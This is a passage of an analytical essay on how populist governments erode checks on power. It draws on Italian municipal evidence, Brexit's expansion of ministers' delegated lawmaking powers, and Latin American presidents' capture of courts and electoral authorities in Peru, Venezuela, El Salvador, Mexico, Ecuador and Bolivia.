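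Bellodi and colleagues tested the idea on Italian municipalities between 1998 and 2020. Towns that elect populists may differ from those that don't, so they compared towns where a populist candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. These towns should be much alike, so later differences between them probably come from who won. They counted a candidate as populist if at least one of six parties on an academic list of populist parties, including the League and the Five Star Movement, supported them. Such candidates stood in 7,897 elections and won 2,164.

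Turnover among senior managers rose under populist mayors. The yearly number of arrivals and departures per manager went up by 0.13, against an average of 0.23. For four managers, the typical number in towns that have any, that is about one extra arrival or departure every two years. The share of managers with a university degree fell by 13.1 percentage points, and the share of public contracts that ran over cost rose by 5.3 points.

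Departures decided by the mayor increased, while voluntary ones hardly changed. That suggests the managers were pushed out, although the largest increase was in a category called "other reasons", which could include either kind of departure. A degree is an imperfect sign of competence, and only 15% of municipalities employ such managers. All the populist parties except Five Star were also right-wing, which makes it hard to separate the effects of populism from those of ideology. About a sixth of the checks by Bellodi and colleagues also showed jumps at victory margins where nothing should have changed. Still, this is the best evidence that populists themselves cause a loss of expertise, though it provides little information about courts or legislatures.

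National leaders have more options than mayors. Scholars of public administration distinguish four approaches, which a government can combine:

- **Dismantling:** the leader abolishes or shrinks parts of the state, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in the 1990s.
- **Capture:** the leader keeps the administration and takes it over. In Hungary, Fidesz put trusted party members in crucial posts and moved local authorities' powers to county offices under central control.
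- **Sabotage:** the agency survives but cannot do its work properly. In his first term Trump appointed opponents of environmental regulation to run the Environmental Protection Agency, and he left senior posts in other agencies empty.
- **Bypassing, or sidelining:** the leader builds a parallel organisation. Mexico's government hired more than 19,000 former party members and sympathisers, known as the Servants of the Nation, to deal directly with citizens.

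How populist leaders treat the administration depends partly on what they want from the state. Leaders who want to use it to direct the economy and society have reason to capture it, while those who distrust it would rather dismantle it. Both are easier where the administration is already fragile. Where it is robust, leaders tend to sabotage or bypass it instead.

A government can weaken checks within its administration without passing a new law, so the changes attract less debate than a bill would. It can move decisions to the centre, cut a unit's budget or leave the unit out of meetings. It can promote loyal staff and make life unpleasant for the rest. It can also stop agencies from sending detailed reports to parliament, which weakens parliament's oversight as well as the officials themselves.

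Trump's second term has combined dismantling with capture. In October 2020 he signed an order, known as Schedule F, that would have made it much easier to dismiss career officials involved in policy. Joe Biden rescinded it, but Trump reinstated and broadened it in 2025, and tens of thousands of civil servants lost their jobs. If that continues, the United States will be a serious test of Weyland's claim that old and rigid institutions can withstand populist governments.

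Capture and bypassing also require many people. Fidesz needed enough loyal and reasonably capable members to fill the posts, and Mexico's government had to recruit its 19,000 Servants and keep paying them. A leader who replaces officials still depends on the new ones, some of whom may have views of their own.

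## Brexit's "take back control" and the growth of ministers' power

The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in a referendum on 23 June 2016. The winning campaign's slogan was "take back control". Brexit is a more direct test of the argument than the record of populist leaders, because voters were ending a delegation rather than choosing who would govern. Wright (2021), in *Short-lived Reparliamentarisation?*, describes EU membership as a double delegation, in which member states passed powers to the EU and the EU passed some of them on to expert agencies and networks of national regulators.

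The government said the main aim of leaving the EU was for Parliament to take back control of the country's laws. But in September 2017 Blackwell, Fowler and Fox, researchers at the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, warned in *Taking Back Control for Brexit and Beyond* that the main Brexit bill would "strengthen the hand of the executive, not Parliament".

### How ministers make law

Both Houses of Parliament can debate and amend an Act line by line, but Acts often leave the details to ministers. Ministers set those details through delegated legislation, usually in a statutory instrument. A Henry VIII power goes further by letting ministers use an instrument to amend or repeal an Act. The name refers to the Statute of Proclamations of 1539, which gave the king's proclamations the force of law.

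The parent Act sets how much say Parliament has over an instrument. Under the negative procedure, the instrument becomes law without a vote unless either House objects, normally within 40 days. MPs can ask for a debate, but the government controls most of the Commons timetable. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the instrument. In the Commons this usually means a committee debate of up to 90 minutes, followed by a vote that Blackwell and colleagues call "pointless". Under the "made affirmative" procedure, a minister's instrument takes effect at once and Parliament votes on it afterwards.

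Parliament normally has to accept or reject a statutory instrument whole. When the first Brexit laws were going through, MPs had not rejected one since 1979. Part of the reason, the constitutional lawyer Stephen Tierney writes in *The Legislative Supremacy of Government*, is that the law allows 109 parliamentarians to hold paid ministerial posts, and all of them are expected to vote with the government.

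### Turning EU law into British law

By 2016 thousands of British rules came from the EU or relied on its institutions. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, evaluated medicines and monitored their safety. Scrapping all these rules on departure would have left large gaps in the law. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 therefore kept the rules as a new category of domestic law, called retained EU law, and gave ministers power to correct whatever would no longer work.

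The government expected to need 800 to 1,000 instruments, most of them under the negative procedure. Grogan (2017), in *The (not so) Great Repeal Bill, part 2*, used one of the government's own examples to show how much a "correction" might cover. Where a British law gave the European Commission a role, ministers could transfer that role to a British body or remove the requirement altogether. Removal would be deregulation, because it would end the supervision that a transfer would preserve, yet Parliament might never debate the choice.

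The volume of legislation was a real problem for ministers. A full 90-minute debate on each of 1,000 instruments would have taken 1,500 hours, compared with the estimated 272 hours Parliament had spent on the Withdrawal Bill itself. Even the House of Lords Constitution Committee, which wanted clear limits on the powers, thought it unrealistic to expect Parliament to define them narrowly.

Blackwell and colleagues objected that the bill fixed the level of scrutiny before anyone knew how ministers would use their powers. They proposed giving parliamentary committees the first 20 days to decide how closely to examine each instrument. Parliament won part of this when committees in each House gained a role in sifting instruments, and it also removed a power for ministers to amend the Withdrawal Act itself. Still, in May 2026 the Hansard Society was again asking for a general sifting system, in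 *Dynamic alignment with EU rules*. It described a move from the negative to the affirmative procedure as going from "one weak form of scrutiny to a slightly less weak one".

Tierney saw the same habit in other legislation. A customs bill contained more than 150 separate powers to make tax law. The Smart Meters Act 2018, which had little to do with Brexit, let ministers amend Acts under the negative procedure. He conceded that unusual times called for some discretion and that Parliament had improved the Withdrawal Bill. But he thought Parliament's scrutiny was sporadic and depended on whether anyone took an interest. His examples suggest that Brexit sped up an existing trend.

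Some of the returning powers moved from technocrats in Brussels to technocrats in Britain, rather than to ministers or MPs. Wright expected the government to give some to expert agencies, because somebody would have to monitor how British rules compared with European ones.

### The months when MPs controlled the agenda

While ministers were gaining powers over the detail of the law, they came close to losing control of Brexit itself. The government planned to start the formal exit process under the royal prerogative, old Crown powers that ministers can use without an Act of Parliament. Gina Miller, a businesswoman, challenged this in court, and ministers suffered their first setback in January 2017, when the Supreme Court ruled that only an Act could authorise the step. Parliament passed one that March.

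The Withdrawal Bill originally gave Parliament no say over the terms of departure. Parliament added a "meaningful vote" on the deal. The prime minister, Theresa May, had lost her majority in the 2017 election and could not win that vote. In December 2018 the Commons found her government in contempt of Parliament for withholding its legal advice, the first such finding in history. She then called off the vote the day before it was due. MPs rejected the deal by a majority of 230 on 15 January 2019, by 149 on 12 March, and by 58 on 29 March.

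MPs also wanted to choose what happened next, but the rules of the Commons give government business priority. Backbenchers can introduce bills, but only 11% of these become law, compared with 94% of government bills. Early in 2019 a cross-party group introduced three bills to limit the prime minister's discretion over delaying the exit date, and none got time for debate. MPs then voted to set aside the rule that gives the government control of the timetable. The group's next attempt, the Cooper/Letwin Bill, became law six days after it was presented.

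MPs could stop ministers from taking the UK out of the EU without a deal, but they could not agree on a different deal. They used the parliamentary time they had taken from the government to hold "indicative votes", in which they could support any of several options for Brexit. In the first round they rejected every one.

May's successor, Boris Johnson, tried to keep Parliament out of the dispute for several weeks. On 28 August 2019 he advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament (end its session) from a date between 9 and 12 September until 14 October. He had promised to leave the EU on 31 October. The government called the suspension routine, but critics thought five weeks was far too long and suspected him of trying to use up the time MPs had left before the deadline. Gina Miller sued again, and the Supreme Court heard her case together with a Scottish one. On 24 September it ruled the prorogation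 unlawful because it prevented Parliament, without reasonable justification, from doing its constitutional work. In October MPs backed Johnson's revised deal in principle by 329 votes to 299, then rejected his timetable for it by 322 to 308. Johnson also had to ask the EU for more time.

Parliament's procedures stayed the same, and Wright suggests that Parliament gained strength only because the government had no majority. Johnson won a majority in December 2019, and his withdrawal legislation became law the next month. The court rulings have lasted better, since even a government with a large majority cannot suspend Parliament just for being inconvenient. But the rulings protect only Parliament's opportunity to decide, so a majority can still choose to give the decision to ministers.

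### The law that was going to expire

In September 2022 the Conservative government that succeeded Johnson's introduced the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Bill. Its "sunset" clause would have made nearly all retained EU law expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers acted to keep it. Ministers could therefore have repealed a law by doing nothing, without a parliamentary vote on it.

The government did not know how many laws it was proposing to let expire. The Department for Business and Trade's *Retained EU Law / Assimilated Law* (2022) dashboard listed 2,417 when it first appeared in June 2022, and the total later reached 6,925. The clause could therefore have repealed thousands of rules that officials had not yet found, without ministers considering whether to keep them. The government dropped the clause before the bill became law in June 2023.

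Ministers kept a broad power under section 14 of the Act to revoke an EU-derived law or replace it with whatever "alternative provision" they considered appropriate, as long as the change did not increase the overall burden of regulation. *The quiet expiry of Brexit's delegated powers*, by Eccles and Chen, quotes one justification, that some EU laws had "less democratic legitimacy than laws initiated by the UK Government". This compared EU laws with those initiated by the government, although the referendum campaign had been about laws made by Parliament.

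Ministers used the power much less than its critics had feared. Eccles and Chen counted 29 uses. The Labour government elected in July 2024 laid only two instruments under the Act's powers in the second half of that year, according to the UK Government's *Assimilated Law Parliamentary Report*. The UK Government reported 12 instruments in the first half of 2025. Of the 6,925 laws, 4,351 remained unchanged in 2026.

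The power expired after 23 June 2026, ten years after the referendum. Eccles and Chen expect this to return influence to Parliament, because many reforms will now need an Act. It probably will, though ministers can still change EU-derived law under other legislation. The UK Government's *Assimilated Law Parliamentary Report* (2026) lists 25 instruments that changed such law in the second half of 2025, and 23 of them relied entirely on other legislation.

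### Moving closer to the EU again

Labour has since decided to follow some EU rules again, and it wants delegated powers to do so. Under the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, ministers can make rules that treat a product meeting a specified EU requirement as also meeting the British one. In November 2026 the UK and the EU announced agreements on food and agricultural standards and on linking their emissions trading schemes. Both require dynamic alignment, so Britain must keep updating its rules as the EU's change.

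The government introduced the *European Partnership Bill* in the UK Parliament on 26 November, the day it published the draft treaties. The bill would let ministers make regulations to implement EU rules that the treaties cover. They could also "designate" an EU regulation, which would then apply in the UK with any later EU amendments, unless ministers provided otherwise. Another clause would let them extend EU rules to cases outside the treaties in order to reduce costs or administrative inconvenience.

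The New Statesman (2026) pointed out that Conservative ministers had used the same kind of Henry VIII powers to move away from the EU. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, now objects that ministers could use the bill to rejoin the EU sector by sector, but MPs gave it their initial approval in December 2026 by 397 votes to 116 (James, Meakin-Durrant and Taylor, 2026, *MPs back Andy Burnham’s new EU deal as it passes first Commons hurdle*). Ministers' powers have thus grown both under governments moving away from the EU and under one moving closer to it.

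The Cabinet Office's *‘Cutting Costs’ (European Partnership) Bill* (2026) calls alignment a "sovereign choice", and projects that the food agreement will add as much as £5.1 billion a year to the economy by 2040. Britain will find that choice harder to make a second time. *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (Fella, 2026) explains that the EU will consult Britain on new rules but give it no vote on them. If Britain refuses a rule, the EU may take "appropriate temporary measures". If Britain ends the food agreement within ten years, it will normally have to pay the EU's costs of restoring border checks. The Hansard Society notes that Norway has never used its right to refuse EU rules under a similar arrangement, the European Economic Area.

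Parliament's say over the treaties themselves is also limited. The government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If MPs vote against the treaty, they delay ratification for another 21 sitting days, and in theory they can keep doing so. But the government decides whether they get time for a vote, and it has often declined to give them any.

### Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast

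Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own legislatures, which control areas such as farming and the environment. EU law used to limit what they could do in those areas. When that limit ended, they might have expected to receive the powers the EU had held.

They received some of them, with conditions. As *‘Taking Back Control’* observes, the 2018 Act let ministers in London give lawmaking power to the Scottish Parliament and take it away. The UK Internal Market Act 2020 added a different kind of restriction by allowing most goods that are lawful in one part of the country to be sold in the others. A strict Scottish product rule may therefore bind Scottish producers without keeping out English goods made to a weaker one.

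The 2023 Act gave powers to both UK and devolved ministers, but UK ministers could also use theirs in devolved areas. Robertson (2026), in *Fifth Bi-Annual Scottish Government REUL Act Update*, lists the instruments for which UK ministers asked for Scottish consent. Under the European Partnership Bill, devolved authorities could likewise make some of the regulations that carry out EU rules, but only a UK minister could designate an EU law to take effect directly. Much of the power that Scotland and Wales did receive went to their ministers rather than their parliaments.

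Northern Ireland left the EU's rules less completely than the rest of the UK and still follows many of them on goods. Its Assembly has the most formal say over new ones, a check that MPs at Westminster do not have. Before the UK government agrees to add a new EU law to the list that applies in Northern Ireland, it must normally win an Assembly vote with support from both unionists and nationalists. The government can proceed without that vote in exceptional circumstances, or if the law would not create a new regulatory border with Great Britain. Amendments to EU laws already on the list apply automatically unless Assembly members use a separate emergency brake.

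### What Brexit should be compared with

In *Taking back control?*, the legal scholar Catherine Barnard (2022) argues that the wrong institution took control. She accepts that Parliament passed the necessary Acts, but says it did so with remarkably little scrutiny. Those Acts then gave ministers large powers, mainly through Henry VIII powers. In her view, government departments in Whitehall gained power at Parliament's expense. The law also became less stable, since ministers can change rules this way at any time with few democratic checks.

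The numbers mostly support her account of where the powers went. It is harder to say whether ministers gained power overall, because they also made a great deal of law before Brexit. Section 2(2) of the European Communities Act 1972 let them carry out EU obligations by statutory instrument, and an instrument could do almost anything an Act could. This was a broad Henry VIII power, and using it did not require the affirmative procedure. Ministers also sat in the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on European laws. A Commons committee sifted about 1,100 EU documents a year, but it had no vote in the Council.

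This reply is a good answer to people who present Brexit as the end of a golden age of parliamentary lawmaking, but it misses a difference in what ministers could decide. Under the 1972 Act, ministers carried out rules that other governments, and usually the elected European Parliament, had also accepted. A British minister who wanted a weaker rule on chemicals had to persuade people she did not control. Under the 2023 Act, she could write the replacement herself, as long as it did not add to the overall burden on business. By leaving the EU, ministers lost their influence over the law of 27 other countries but gained more freedom to change the law at home.

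Barnard's case is stronger if one compares Brexit with the parliamentary control the government promised. That standard may be too strict, because no government could have passed a separate Act for every correction. A fairer comparison is with other ways ministers could have carried out Brexit. Blackwell and colleagues designed their scrutiny system to fit within the existing 28- and 40-day periods without changing the law on statutory instruments. Ministers could have accepted most of it and still left the EU on time, which suggests that part of their gain in power came from preference rather than necessity.

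Defenders of the process also say that the powers were temporary. Some were, and ministers did lose the section 14 power on schedule. But the changes ministers make with a temporary power can last indefinitely, and new powers have tended to arrive as old ones expire. Ministers seldom used section 14, but this is only partly reassuring, since Pettit's standard rules out relying on their goodwill.

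The best reply to Barnard is that voters can now remove the ministers who hold the power. While Britain was a member, electing a new government was not enough to change an EU rule, because the other members might refuse. In 2024 British voters removed the party that had written the 2018 and 2023 Acts. They may not have had food regulation in mind, but the new government used the section 14 power sparingly and turned back towards European standards.

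### What citizens gained

The table applies the five tests of who holds a decision to an ordinary rule, such as a limit on pesticide residues in food.

| Test | As an EU member | After leaving, without alignment | With the proposed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule? | EU institutions, with British ministers and MEPs taking part | Usually UK ministers, under powers from Parliament | EU institutions, after consulting the UK |
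| Who can block it? | Enough other governments, or the European Parliament | Either House in theory, though MPs almost never do | The UK, at the risk of EU countermeasures |
| Who can find out? | Anyone who follows EU documents, with a Commons committee sifting them | Anyone who reads the instrument, with little debate to explain it | Anyone who follows EU documents, but that Commons committee no longer exists |
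| Who can reverse it? | EU institutions, or the UK by leaving | A new minister or Parliament | EU institutions, or the UK by ending the treaty, possibly at a cost |
| What does it cost an ordinary person? | A letter to an MP or MEP, or a lawsuit | A letter to an MP, or a lawsuit | A letter to an MP, or a lawsuit |

Citizens gained most clearly in their power to reverse rules, because they can now elect a government that can undo the last one's rules without the agreement of other countries. They also gained some power over setting rules, since the ministers who write them now answer only to British voters. This second gain is smaller than it looks, because ministers often decide without a debate and voters rarely hear about it.

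Brexit probably left citizens less able to block rules. Foreign governments and the European Parliament, which few British people followed, did sometimes stop proposals. Nothing as strong has replaced them, because the Commons so seldom rejects a statutory instrument. Challenging a regulation in court has hardly changed for an ordinary person, who still needs to know that the regulation exists and be able to pay a lawyer.

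The cheapest improvement would have been to help Parliament find out what new regulations do. Britain's statutory instruments are public and fairly short, and a well-staffed committee could explain the important ones. Instead, the Commons has abolished its European Scrutiny Committee just as Britain is preparing to follow a stream of new European rules. In May 2026, an MP or peer asked the Leader of the House of Commons what he was doing to help Parliament scrutinise regulations under the planned bill. He replied that Parliament would examine them "in the usual way", according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Relations with EU* (2026).

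## Latin American presidents who removed checks in the people's name

Brexit gave British ministers more power, but voters could still remove them, and did so in 2024. Several Latin American presidents went further and took over the courts and electoral authorities that voters rely on to remove a government. These presidents usually had the support of a large majority, and the institutions they acted against had often deserved their bad reputation.

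### The usual sequence

Alberto Fujimori in Peru governed from the right and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela from the left, but they and others followed a similar path:

1. **A mandate:** a candidate wins by attacking parties and courts that many voters already despise.
2. **A way around the old rules:** the president calls an assembly to write a new constitution, governs by emergency decree, or wins enough seats to amend the constitution alone.
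3. **Control of courts and electoral bodies:** supporters replace the people who could rule against the president or run a fair vote.
4. **Longer terms:** the new judges or legislators let the president stay.

Each step makes the next one easier. For example, a friendly court can approve a re-election that the old court would have blocked. The order varies, and Nayib Bukele in El Salvador replaced the judges before he had an emergency. Mexico has not reached the fourth step, because its presidents still serve a single six-year term.

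### Peru: closing Congress

Fujimori, a university rector with almost no party behind him, won the presidency in 1990. Peru had hyperinflation and was at war with the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path, and his supporters were a minority in Congress. On 5 April 1992 he closed Congress with the army's help, suspended the constitution and began dismissing judges. Peruvians call this the *autogolpe*, or self-coup.

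Within 48 hours of Fujimori dissolving Peru's Congress, the pollster Apoyo had found that 71% of people in Lima approved, according to Infobae (2022). Palmer argues in *Perú 1992* that Fujimori had planned the move carefully, weighed its drawbacks and knew he had public support.

Under pressure from other governments, Fujimori held elections for a new Congress that November. The new Congress wrote a constitution that let him run again, and voters approved it in 1993 by only about 52% to 48%. The Los Angeles Times' *A Year Later, Peru’s Leader Defends Coup* (1993) reported that, a year after the closure, the new Congress was doing his bidding and his approval was above 60%. Fujimori told the newspaper that Boris Yeltsin would manage Russia better if he too could shut his parliament, which Yeltsin sent tanks against six months later.

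Fujimori won again in 1995 with 64% of the vote. The next year Congress passed a law that excluded his first term from the term limit. When three judges of the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the law could not apply to him, Congress dismissed them. He began a third term in July 2000 but fled to Japan in November after a video showed his intelligence chief bribing an opposition congressman.

Fujimori argued that Peru would have collapsed if he had left Congress open. But Ipsos (2012) points out that the government had beaten hyperinflation in 1990 with the support of the elected Congress. The police unit that caught Shining Path's leader in September 1992 also existed before the coup. Fujimori could reply that Congress was obstructing his later reforms and his security laws, but that is a much weaker reason for closing it.

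### Venezuela: a new constitution, then a new court

Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in December 1998 with 56% of the vote. Output per worker had fallen by 32% in twenty years. Only 0.8% of Venezuelans had confidence in the judiciary, according to a United Nations survey quoted by Human Rights Watch, and candidates of all parties had promised to clean it up.

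Chávez wanted an elected assembly to write a new constitution, but the existing one did not provide for such a body. On 19 January 1999 the Supreme Court issued two decisions that made one possible, according to ConstitutionNet's *Constitutional history*. Voters backed the assembly in April and gave Chávez's supporters more than 90% of its seats in July. In August the assembly declared a judicial emergency and began removing judges. In December voters approved the new constitution, which replaced the Supreme Court, lengthened the president's term from five years to six and allowed immediate re-election.

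The constitution also gave citizens a new power to force a national vote on removing an official if 20% of registered voters signed a petition after the midpoint of the official's term. In 2002, after a military coup removed Chávez for two days, his opponents began collecting signatures.

Their first petition asked only for a non-binding vote. The Electoral Council accepted it, but the Supreme Court ruled that the council had not been legally constituted, overturned its decision and appointed a new council with a pro-government majority. The new council rejected a second petition because people had signed it too early. Nearly 3.5 million people signed a third, this time at official stations. The council threw out 375,000 of those signatures and told another 1.2 million signers to come back and confirm theirs. More than half of them did, and the vote took place on 15 August 2004. Chávez won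 it with over 59%.

While the recall was pending, the governing coalition enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32. Observers thought the old court was split evenly between President Chávez's allies and critics. Human Rights Watch reported that the new law let a slim majority of legislators choose the extra judges. It also let them remove judges by simple majority, although the constitution required two-thirds. Supporters said the judges had too much work, but four justices and a former justice told Human Rights Watch that only two or three of the court's six chambers struggled with their caseloads. The law added two judges to every chamber. The enlarged court then stopped acting as a check on the president, according to an account of Chávez's record published by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups.

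A referendum is a weak check if the president can keep repeating the question. In December 2007, Venezuelan voters narrowly rejected a package of amendments that would have let Chávez run for re-election indefinitely. He held another referendum in February 2009, on term limits alone, and won with about 55% of the vote.

The court and the electoral council outlasted Hugo Chávez. After the July 2024 presidential election, the council declared his successor, Nicolás Maduro, the winner without publishing detailed results, and the court endorsed the announcement. Tally sheets that the opposition had collected from most polling stations showed that Maduro had lost heavily.

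American forces seized Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In October she promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but gave no date, according to MercoPress's *I am the right person* (2026). She said that only someone who knew the inner workings of the state could lead the transition, which is an unusually technocratic argument for a political heir of Chávez.

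The legislature has begun to replace the Supreme Court's judges. It chose the deputies for the first stage unanimously, according to De La Cruz's *National Assembly forms preliminary commission to appoint new TSJ magistrates* (2026). Civil society will have 12 of the 23 seats on the committee that screens candidates. But legislators appoint all 23 members, according to Ciudad CCS's *AN sanciona por unanimidad la reforma parcial de la Ley del TSJ*, and most of the opposition boycotted the election that produced this legislature.

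### What happened to people who signed

Chávez had warned on national television that anyone who signed against him would leave a name, an identity card number and a fingerprint. A billboard in Caracas said that votes were secret but signatures were not. Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, posted the lists of signers on his website, saying that citizens could check whether the opposition had forged their signatures.

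In 2004 somebody turned the list from the third petition into a program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. An official who typed in an identity card number could see whether that person had signed, their address, and whether they took part in several government social programmes, so whoever built it had merged electoral records with welfare records. The program spread widely through the public sector after Chávez won the recall vote, and people began to report that they had lost their jobs because of it.

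*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) used the same database to test those reports. The database gave each voter's date of birth and the neighbourhood where they voted, and the researchers inferred sex from first names. Those three facts usually identify one person, so the researchers could match voters to people in the national household survey, which recorded jobs and pay. They divided the 145,937 people they matched into those who had signed at least one petition and those who had signed none, and tracked the gap in jobs and pay between the two groups from 1997 to 2006.

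More than 4.7 million people had signed at least one petition. The employment gap between signers and everyone else was roughly constant until 2004, then shifted by 1.5 percentage points to the signers' disadvantage in 2005 and 2006. Their pay fell by 5% relative to everyone else's. The version that Hsieh and colleagues (2011) later published in a journal puts the fall in employment at 1.3 points, or about 13 fewer people in work for every 1,000 signers in the labour force.

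The main doubt is whether the list caused the losses. People may have signed because they expected Chávez's policies to hurt them, and those policies might have cut their pay even if nobody had looked them up on the list. The steady gap before 2004 makes this less likely, because Chávez had already been in office for five years, but it does not rule out new policies that began after the recall and hurt the same people. The data also do not identify who decided to dismiss or underpay anyone. Still, the timing of the losses and the government's earlier statements about signers both support the view that the list caused them.

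The constitution had given citizens a real power to reverse an election, but ordinary people who signed to use it lost about a twentieth of their income. Maisanta was very simple software, and it still depended on managers willing to look people up and act on what they found.

### El Salvador: removing the judges first

Bukele won the presidency in 2019 against the two parties that had governed El Salvador since its civil war. His party, Nuevas Ideas (New Ideas), won a supermajority in the legislature in 2021. On its first day, 1 May, the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (Colón and Ramazzini, 2026) quotes Malcolm Cartagena, an electoral expert, as saying the removals "completely broke the balance of power". That September, the replacement judges ruled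 that Bukele could run again, although the constitution banned successive terms.

The emergency came later, in March 2022, when gangs killed 87 people in three days and the legislature suspended several rights of people under arrest. It renewed the suspension every month, while police and soldiers detained more than 80,000 people, many with little evidence against them. The official murder rate, once among the highest in the world, fell to one of the lowest in the Americas. Bukele won re-election in 2024 with more than 80% of the vote. A count of weakened checks leaves out that many Salvadorans could walk through their own neighbourhoods without paying a gang for the first time in years.

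The remaining obstacle to a longer stay was that two successive legislatures had to approve any constitutional amendment, which gave voters an election in between to stop it. Amnesty International (2025) reported that the legislature removed this requirement. On 31 July 2025 legislators used the shorter procedure to abolish presidential term limits, lengthen the term from five years to six and end run-off elections. They also cut Bukele's current term by two years so that he could run under the new rules in 2027. International IDEA's *El Salvador* (2025) notes that they ratified these changes without debate.

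El Salvador's Assembly voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite presidential re-election and six-year terms. Ana Figueroa, the deputy who proposed the changes, said the aim was "to empower Salvadorans", according to Dominican Today's *El Salvador's Assembly greenlights indefinite presidential re-election and six-year terms* (2025). Her argument has some force, because a term limit does stop voters from choosing someone they may want, but it also protects them from a president who has had ten years to arrange the next election. By 2026 President Bukele's side had cut the number of legislative seats and municipalities, a governing-party insider ran the electoral tribunal, and the state was refusing to pay opposition parties their public funding.

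Bukele filed his candidacy in November 2026, promising that conditions would allow parties to compete and foreign observers to attend (García, 2026, *Haremos historia, otra vez*). The tribunal then made his candidacy official (Pérez, *Tribunal Supremo Electoral oficializa candidatura de Nayib Bukele para elecciones de 2027*). The election is on 28 February 2027, and a third term would take him to 14 years in power. A university poll in June gave him 80.5% approval, but it also found that most Salvadorans thought criticising the government could have consequences, so some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise it to a pollster. He is probably still very popular, but it is getting harder to tell how popular.

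### Mexico: electing the judges

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador lost several important cases in Mexico's Supreme Court, including one over his changes to electoral law. In February 2024 he proposed that voters elect every judge in the country. That June his ally Claudia Sheinbaum won the presidency with about 60% of the vote, and the coalition led by their party, Morena, won two-thirds of the lower house. Congress approved the judicial reform in September, before López Obrador left office.

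Mexico's first judicial elections took place on 1 June 2025, for about 2,600 posts, including the whole Supreme Court. Turnout was between 12.57% and 13.32%, according to Reuters' *Mexico's judicial election turnout likely around 13%, electoral authority says* (2025), compared with 60% in the vote a year earlier. About a fifth of the votes were invalid, either by mistake or on purpose, according to Mexico News Daily's *Fewer than 1 in 7 Mexicans voted in first-ever judicial elections*. About one in ten eligible voters therefore cast a valid vote.

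The ballot for the nine Supreme Court seats alone had 64 candidates. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is German and liberal, calculated that a voter who spent 15 minutes on each would need 16 hours. Many voters brought *acordeones*, or cheat sheets, showing whom to choose. Committees named by the president, Congress and the judiciary had drawn up the lists of candidates, and Morena controlled the presidency and Congress. Citizens normally count the votes at Mexican polling stations, but this time electoral officials counted them in their own offices.

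Judges aligned with Morena now dominate Mexico's Supreme Court. Party loyalists also control the court that settles federal election disputes and a new tribunal that can dismiss judges, according to a New York Times report carried by WLRN (2025). The tribunal may matter most in the long run, because even independent judges must consider that it could dismiss them.

Mora reports in *Low Turnout Mars Mexico's Bid to Elect Its Judges* that Sheinbaum called the vote a "complete success". Her side can point out that presidents and senators chose the old Supreme Court without asking voters. Polling also supports the idea, if not the execution, since 72% of Mexicans described the judicial elections as necessary, according to AS/COA (2025), a policy forum in New York. Only three of the 11 sitting justices ran, all of them López Obrador's appointees. By not running, the justices critical of the government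 gave voters no chance to keep them.

A decree of June 2026 moved the next judicial elections from 2027 to 4 June 2028 and changed how candidates reach the ballot. Sheinbaum gave logistical reasons for the delay, but LatinNews' *Mexico* (2026) described the changes as a tacit admission that the first vote had gone badly. In September José Ramón Cossío, a former justice, said the elected judges had not yet gained legitimacy and could do so only through their rulings. He also described a serious backlog of cases (Rodríguez, *A un año de elección judicial*, 2026).

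One check did hold in 2026, when the lower house rejected Sheinbaum's amendment to change how parties win seats through proportional representation and to cut their public funding. The vote on 11 March was 259 to 234 in favour, about 70 votes short of the required two-thirds, according to Mexico News Daily's *Time for plan B*. Two small parties in her coalition refused to support the amendment because both stood to lose seats, AS/COA explains. Their motive was selfish, but their refusal protected smaller parties in general, and a check that works through self-interest may be more reliable than one that needs brave officials. Sheinbaum plans to try again after the 2027 elections, according to The Rio Times' *Sheinbaum to Retry Mexico Election Overhaul* (2026).

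### Where the sequence broke down

Rafael Correa in Ecuador took the first three steps. After his constituent assembly pushed Congress aside, voters approved a new constitution in 2008, and in 2011 they narrowly let a temporary three-member council reorganise the courts. In 2015 his legislators abolished term limits, but after street protests they delayed the change, so he could not run in 2017. He backed his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, who won and then turned against him. In February 2018 Moreno asked voters to restore the limits, and 64% agreed.

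In February 2016, Evo Morales, Bolivia's first Indigenous president, lost his own referendum on whether he could run for a fourth term, with 51% voting against. The next year, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that term limits violated his human rights, and he ran again. Bolivians had elected the tribunal's judges in 2011 from a list drawn up by a legislature his party controlled, and about 60% of the ballots were blank or spoiled. This is an awkward precedent for Mexico, since a court chosen by popular vote helped a president overrule the voters. Morales resigned in November 2019 after a disputed vote count, weeks of protest, a police mutiny and a public suggestion from the head of the army that he step down.

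A country can't rely much on either kind of ending. Ecuador's depended on a successor changing his mind, and in Bolivia a general helped decide when a president who had ignored the voters left office.

### The case for removing these checks

Supporters of these presidents say the public had never controlled the institutions the presidents removed. In Venezuela, two parties had divided court posts between them for decades, and judges often owed their careers to one of them. Most Mexicans thought their judicial system was corrupt and nepotistic and let criminals go free. When judges in such a system cite the constitution to block an elected president, they may be protecting their friends.

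This is a good argument for replacing judges, but not for letting the president's allies choose the new ones. In 2004, each sitting justice on Venezuela's Supreme Court had won the votes of at least two-thirds of the legislature. That threshold normally forces a government to find candidates its opponents can accept, and Chávez's coalition abandoned it when it became inconvenient.

Some of the new constitutions also included people the old ones had left out. Venezuela's constitution reserved seats in the legislature for Indigenous peoples. In Bolivia, 61% of voters approved a constitution in 2009 that made 36 Indigenous languages official and let Indigenous communities run some of their own affairs. Later governments have found these rights hard to take away, and the rights do not depend on Morales's or Chávez's motives.

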